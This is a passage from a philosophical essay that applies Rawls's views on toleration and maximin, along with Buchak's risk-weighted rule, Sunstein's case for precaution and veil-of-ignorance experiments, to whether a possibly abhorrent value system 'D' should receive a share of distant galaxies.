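
Suppose D's holders are not cruel but would exclude every other system if they could. Rawls argues, in a similar case, that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others deny it equal liberty, because a complaint appeals to a principle that both sides accept. The sect might answer that it follows a general principle that everyone must obey God. Rawls replies that people can agree to obey God without agreeing on who has the authority to interpret God's will, and that each person will insist on deciding that for themselves.

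This does not mean that others may suppress the sect. Citizens have a duty to uphold a just constitution even when another group is ready to act unjustly, and third parties can object to an injustice even when the sect itself cannot. Rawls says tolerant people may force the sect to respect the liberty of others, but may restrict the sect's own liberty only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their security and free institutions are in danger. On this view, D's holders could not complain about being excluded, but their intolerance alone would not justify excluding them.

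Rawls can be patient with an intolerant sect because he expects people who benefit from just institutions to become attached to them. The sect should therefore become more tolerant over time, unless it is strong enough to impose its will at once or grows too fast for that attachment to form. In those cases, he says, philosophy alone cannot settle what to do.

Those exceptions could easily apply to D. A group with its own galaxies would not develop under its neighbours' institutions, and it could keep growing as long as there were stars to settle. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) no longer assumes that a stable, just society will be fairly homogeneous in its basic moral beliefs, and he accepts that irreconcilable doctrines are permanent. This does not refute his hope that intolerant sects will become tolerant, because people can disagree for ever and still tolerate one another. But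 D's neighbours should not expect its holders to adopt their values.

### Evidence of harm and irreversible mistakes

Rawls would let the government restrict liberty of conscience only when harm to public order is "reasonably certain or imminent", so even a probable harm is sometimes not enough. The government must establish this threat with evidence that everyone can accept, drawn from ordinary observation and uncontroversial science.

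Rawls illustrates the requirement of public evidence with two old arguments for intolerance. Aquinas reasoned that corrupting people's faith is worse than counterfeiting money, so if rulers may justly execute forgers, they may certainly execute heretics. His argument depends on a dogma about the soul that others have no reason to accept. Rousseau predicted that people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed to be damned, so he would not tolerate sects that taught there was no salvation outside the church. Rawls says experience has not borne out this prediction. He considers Rousseau's mistake less serious than Aquinas's because evidence could correct it.

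The standard is roughly the reverse of precaution as the Wingspread participants understood it. Rawls puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict liberty and tells them to wait until they are nearly sure. His standard is somewhat less strict when he discusses intolerant sects, where he refers to considerable risks, but citizens still may not act on mere suspicion.

Suppose that restricting a harmless group is *c* times as bad as tolerating a dangerous one. Restriction then does less expected harm only if the chance that the group is dangerous is above *c*/(*c* + 1). If we take "reasonably certain" to mean 95%, *c* must be 19. If tolerating a dangerous group is instead 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the threshold drops to about 5%. The standard therefore depends heavily on which mistake is worse, though Rawls would object to weighing liberty this way.

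A high value of *c* is easier to defend in an ordinary country, because police who wrongly tolerate a dangerous group can usually act on better evidence later. But evidence about a galaxy ten million light years away is ten million years old when it arrives, and any response takes at least another ten million years to get there. By the time harm looked imminent to outsiders, it would have been going on for longer than humans have existed, so Rawls's standard would offer the victims very little protection.

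Yet wrongly excluding D might also be irreversible, if other groups settled the galaxies that D would have received. The parties could therefore keep those galaxies empty, as a reserve, while they looked for more evidence. Few galaxies would be lost by waiting, but D's holders and their rivals would have a reason to keep fighting over the reserve. Rawls wants a constitution to settle basic liberties once and for all partly to avoid this kind of conflict, since groups that can reopen the question will keep old disputes alive in the hope of a better deal.

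The reserve also need not affect anyone's liberty of conscience. D's holders could worship, argue and recruit under Rawls's strict standard, while the parties applied a more cautious one to irreversible grants of distant galaxies. Irreversibility seems to justify restricting those grants on less evidence, but it doesn't justify relying on a different kind of evidence. Anyone can check whether a group has plans for prisons or a record of torturing captives. The claim that D's temples are worthless is closer to Aquinas's claim about heresy, and waiting a million years would not turn it into public evidence.

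### An ethics of creation

Rawls might reject this exercise as an "ethics of creation", his name for moral philosophy that tries to choose among all possible worlds. He accepts that people have a natural religious interest in such a choice but thinks the choice is probably beyond human comprehension. If even the laws of nature were open to choice, his parties would know nothing about themselves or their world and would have no basis for deciding. They need a limited set of options and some inclinations of their own.

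The parties dividing the reachable universe know the laws of physics and roughly how many galaxies there are, and the claimants are groups with aims that people actually hold. The choice is therefore narrower than one among all possible worlds, which gives the problem some of the structure that Rawls requires. But the parties don't know what the societies they are choosing for will be like. Rawls relies on general facts about human psychology and economics, and nobody knows how much of either would still apply to D's descendants after a hundred million years in their own galaxy.

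The choice also affects who will exist, since some divisions would create vast numbers of people who would never live under others. This makes the parties more like creators than citizens agreeing on a constitution. Rawls says the original position is not an assembly of everyone who could ever live, because it would then lose its clear sense and stop being a natural guide to intuition. An assembly of all possible value systems would have the same problem. For every system under which galaxies should be full of temples, one could invent another under which they should contain none, and no division could satisfy both.

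Rawls's doubt therefore rules out a veil that covers every conceivable value system, but not one that covers the systems people hold now. The parties can still take account of later generations, because they must accept what their principles would mean for whoever comes to exist. They should also keep the principles simple. Rawls says that, other things being equal, a conception of justice is better if it rests on simpler general facts and does not depend on elaborate calculations about theoretical possibilities. A protected share that nobody may use to harm others meets this test fairly well, but a division that depended on whether dust clouds can protect a star system from a richer attacker would not.

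## Rules for when the conditions hold only in part

Real choices about D would rarely meet all three of Rawls's conditions. Someone might think that D's chance of being right lies between 0.2 and 0.8, fear serious harm from it, and still care a great deal about the good it could do. Rawls's rule for combining the conditions helps little here, because it requires a guaranteed level that is at least reasonably satisfactory. This person could follow maximin and ignore what they know about the probabilities, maximise expected value and give the worst outcome no special weight, or use a rule between the two.

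### Securing a floor, then maximising

Under one such rule, the chooser rejects every option whose worst outcome falls below a set floor, then takes the remaining option with the highest expected value. Average utility with a social minimum, which Rawls weighs against the difference principle in his second comparison, works similarly. Rawls admits that his maximin argument for the liberties "does not give much support to the difference principle" against this rival.

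Much of the dispute is about how high the minimum should be. In his earlier book, Rawls suggested that people who set a minimum might be following the difference principle without realising it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that they could instead set it at what people need for a decent life. Rawls accepted the correction but still thought this minimum too low. People who have too little may become resentful and turn to violence, or grow cynical and withdraw from public life. Rawls granted that a decent minimum would prevent the violence, but doubted that it would prevent the withdrawal.

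Withdrawal matters less in a division of space, because D's holders could retreat to their own galaxies without harming others much. Resentful holders, however, might fight. A chooser could therefore set the minimum for D's holders high enough to keep the peace, although this again rewards groups for looking dangerous.

### What groups chose in experiments

In the 1980s, Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey began testing which principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports 98 experiments with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Groups of five studied four principles for distributing income and had to pass a test on them. The first maximised the lowest income, and the second maximised the average income. The third maximised the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and the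 fourth maximised the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor.

The next table uses one of their practice problems to show how three of the principles differ. The averages assume that the five income classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $21,600 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $20,000 | None of the three |
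| 3 | $14,000 | $21,200 | Highest average with a floor of $13,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,200 | Highest floor |

In most versions, each group then had to agree unanimously on a principle by secret ballot. If the group agreed, each member drew an income class at random, and the experimenters paid them according to a distribution that fitted the principle. If the group did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

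Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78% chose a floor with no limit on incomes above it. Ten chose the highest average, and only one chose the highest floor. One student wanted everyone to have the basics and added, "After that I don't really care." Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the experimenters ended the discussion at the first impasse.

The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. Their choices ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with averages of $10,000 to $11,000 at the three North American universities and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. Location and the members' attitudes to redistribution together explained 57% of the variation.

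Later experiments give maximin little more support. In Wolf and Lenger's *Choosing Inequality* (2013), incomes depended largely on inheritance, yet participants accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong floor. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, people preferred more equal distributions behind the veil than in front of it, but only a minority followed maximin. *Decisions behind the veil* found wide support for utilitarianism and for fair equality of opportunity. Huang, Greene and Bazerman's *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019) found, in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants, that reasoning from behind a veil led people to favour the greater good.

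The main exception is an experiment by Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*. They argue that earlier studies didn't really test Rawls, because losing a few dollars doesn't deprive anyone of the means to carry out their life plans. In their experiment, each participant chose how to divide tokens between two players without knowing which player they would be. The options included 240 tokens for one and none for the other, and 80 for each. Every 20 tokens taken from the richer player gave the poorer one only 10. Each player then earned 30 tokens for every on-screen slider they moved to exactly 50. Players who had received at least 75 tokens could see the slider's position as a number, and the others had to judge it by eye.

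Only the even split let both players see the number, and a clear majority chose it. More than a third still did so when losing the number mattered less. But the participants may have been maximising their expected earnings, so their choices do not show that they were following maximin. The even split costs 40 tokens on average, and Teng and colleagues calculate that a player recovers this if seeing the number helps them finish three more sliders. The result fits Rawls's bent utility curve, on which maximin and expected utility recommend the same choice.

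None of these experiments closely resembles the decision about D. The participants were dividing money, which they all wanted, and nobody could use their share to torture anyone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer give the popular choice some moral authority because the students had to reason impartially, but many people can reason impartially and still be wrong. The experiments do suggest that people from different backgrounds can agree more easily on having a floor than on its height.

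### A small share and a ban on cruelty

The height of the floor makes a great difference in D's case. Suppose *k* is 1 and the chooser wants a future worth at least 0.1 whether D is right or abhorrent. D's share must then be between 9.1% and 45%. Within those limits, the share depends on the chooser's credence in D. A chooser whose credence is below 0.67 would give D 9.1%, and one whose credence is higher would give it 45%.

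If *k* is 20, no division guarantees 0.1. The highest possible floor is about 0.055, the level that can be guaranteed when the chooser may pick any share. Insisting on that floor is the same as following maximin. A floor of 0.05 leaves a little room, allowing shares between 4.0% and 4.5%.

A ban on cruelty would make including D easier to justify by lowering *k*. With a 10% share for D, inclusion has a better worst outcome than exclusion if *k* is below 8.9. With a 1% share, *k* only has to be below 98, so inclusion could pass this test even without a ban. But the ban might also destroy some of the good that D would do if it were right. If the ban halved the value of D's tenth, including D would then yield 0.059 instead of 0.109, still more than the 0.01 from excluding it. If everything good according to D required what others call cruelty, the ban would leave nothing to gain from including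 D.

Suppose the ban prevents all of D's harm while it lasts, and *k* returns to 20 if it fails. Maximin then treats a 10% share as if there were no ban, as long as the ban could realistically fail. A chooser who can estimate how long the ban will last could apply maximin only to the moral question. If good and harm accumulate evenly over time, inclusion passes this test when D's holders are expected to be free of the ban for less than 44.5% of the future.

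A ban would be hard to maintain for a billion years. If the chance of failure were the same each year and the ban could not be restored, that chance would have to be below about one in 750 million. No human institution has lasted even a hundred-thousandth of a billion years. The permanent constitution that Forethought imagines might do better, but it could also make a badly written ban permanent. If star systems are easy to defend, outsiders could not enter by force to stop cruelty, so the inspectors would have to be there from the start.

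In his 2001 book, Rawls says that stable institutions must generate their own support, because cooperation would soon collapse if many people always acted strategically. A ban would therefore be safest if the group it restrained came to believe in it. Those who most need restraining are the least likely to believe in it, which is a good reason to keep their share small enough that a failed ban would not be a catastrophe.

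### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A floor treats an outcome just below it very differently from one just above it. Lara Buchak's rule, which favoured extinction in Pettigrew's model, avoids this by giving worse outcomes more weight without ignoring the others. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) illustrates the rule with a choice between law school and music school. Law offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, music offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10, and failure at either is worth 0. The expected values are 0.99 and 1, so an expected-value maximiser narrowly chooses music. A cautious person might square the chances of success before calculating, which lowers the value of law to 0.98 and of music to 0.1. A musical career would have to be worth more than 98 for this person to choose music.

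Buchak considers many degrees of caution reasonable, but she excludes maximin because it gives no weight to the chance of things going very well. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person might care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. Squaring the probability of the better half reduces its weight from 1/2 to 1/4 and leaves 3/4 for the worse half, a ratio of three to one.

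For D, the calculation starts with each option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. At *k* = 1 and a credence of 0.5, this gives:

- Exclude D: 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.258
- Include D at a 10% share: 0.109 + 0.25 × 0.691 = 0.282

So a cautious chooser includes D, although exclusion has the higher expected value, 0.505 to 0.455, because exclusion is the bigger gamble at *k* = 1. It could end at 0.01 or 1, whereas inclusion could end at 0.109 or 0.8. The chooser still includes D if the chances are raised to any power above about 1.6. At *k* = 20, inclusion is the bigger gamble. Inclusion's value falls to −1.1 + 0.25 × 1.209 = −0.798, so the cautious chooser excludes D.

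This rule also makes compromise easier. With linear value, an expected-value maximiser who can choose any share will give D everything or nothing. The next table compares that choice with the squared rule at *k* = 1.

| Credence that D is right | Best share under expected value | Best share with squared chances |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.42 to 0.67 | Nothing | 33% |
| 0.67 to 0.82 | Everything | 33% |
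| Above 0.82 | Everything | Everything |

The middle share is the one that maximin recommends. At *k* = 20, the squared rule gives D this share, about 4.5%, when the credence in D is between 0.79 and 0.98, and nothing when the credence is lower. Someone who follows the rule and is 80% sure of D would therefore give it about 4.5%, while an expected-value maximiser would give it nothing.

The rule needs a probability, so a chooser with only a range of credences must first decide how to use the range. Like maximin, it also depends on levels. Adding 1 to both outcomes in which D is right would reverse the result at *k* = 1, giving exclusion 1.003 and inclusion 0.877.

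Repeating a gamble usually makes caution less important. As Buchak points out, two people may disagree about whether to take $4 or flip a coin for $10, but almost everyone would prefer a long series of the coin flips to a long series of $4 payments. Granting D many small shares instead of one large one would not reduce the risk of including it in the same way, because the grants, unlike the coin flips, are not independent. If D's aims are abhorrent in one galaxy, they are abhorrent in all of them. Giving shares to several different value systems would spread the moral risk better.

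Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should assume they are as cautious as anyone could reasonably be. For example, a car-pool driver who finds the back seat belts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but does not need it to fix the belts and arrive late. The chooser is deciding for future people whose attitudes are unknown, so Buchak's argument suggests using the five-to-one limit. At *k* = 1, this lowers the credence needed to give D its tenth from 0.42 to about 0.35. However, the argument is about risks to people's own lives, and it may not extend to the risk of following the wrong morality.

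### Sunstein's limited case for maximin

Buchak applies her rule to a simplified choice between two climate policies. Unrestricted industry carries a 5% chance of disastrous warming of six degrees, a figure she attributes to the IPCC's 2007 report. Her other numbers are illustrative. The disaster is worth −10,000 to future people, and industry is otherwise worth 500 to them. Limiting emissions lowers the chance of disaster to 1% but is otherwise worth 0. Industry has the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. Squaring the chance of avoiding disaster makes limiting emissions the better policy, at −199 compared with −524.

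Sunstein would be suspicious of this kind of reasoning. According to Buchak, he thinks the precautionary principle codifies an irrational habit of reacting to the size of a harm while neglecting its probability. She agrees that people are bad at estimating probabilities but denies that it is irrational to give bad outcomes extra weight once those estimates are reasonable.

Sunstein thinks that maximin usually makes people worse off, but that it can be sensible in regulation when officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and preventing it would not mean very high costs or the loss of very large gains. Permanently excluding D fits the last condition poorly, because at *k* = 20 it gives up about ten times what it guarantees. Refusing D a share until its holders admit inspectors would give up much less.

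### Decisions that can be reversed

If the chooser can correct a mistake, the level they can guarantee may rise. Suppose that *k* is 20, value accumulates evenly over time, and conclusive evidence about D arrives after 1% of the future has passed. The chooser could give D a tenth on trial and take it back if D proved abhorrent. Or the chooser could leave that tenth empty and give it to D only if D proved right.

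| Option | If D is right | If D is abhorrent | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude D permanently | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Include D permanently | 0.109 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Give D a trial share | 0.109 | 0.979 | 0.109 |
| Keep D's tenth in reserve | 0.108 | 0.999 | 0.108 |

Either reversible option guarantees about eleven times as much as permanently excluding D, so maximin no longer favours permanent exclusion, even at *k* = 20.

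All this depends on what evidence the chooser can get. No observation is likely to show whether D's ultimate aims are right, and if the chooser learns nothing, they face the original choice again with almost the same worst outcomes. Evidence about cruelty is easier to find, because a trial would show how D's holders treat people in their power, which a reserve cannot show. But taking back a trial share is harder than keeping a reserve, and if D's holders could defend their tenth, the trial's worst outcome would again be −1.1.

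Making a share revocable can also damage trust. Rawls borrows an analogy from Peter Murrell, in which a company like Dunkin' Donuts sets terms for the people who run its shops. It could bargain with each separately and demand more whenever a shop prospered, or it could set one fixed percentage and clear minimum standards for everyone. Rawls thinks the fixed terms work better because shopkeepers can invest without fearing that the company will demand more later. D's holders would have a similar fear if their rivals could end the trial whenever they liked, so the agreement should specify in advance exactly what would end it, such as torturing captives.

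The trial could begin with a single nearby galaxy, while the rest of D's possible share stayed in reserve. If D's holders turned cruel and refused to leave, but could not expand, the loss at *k* = 20 would be about a billionth of what the universe could be worth.
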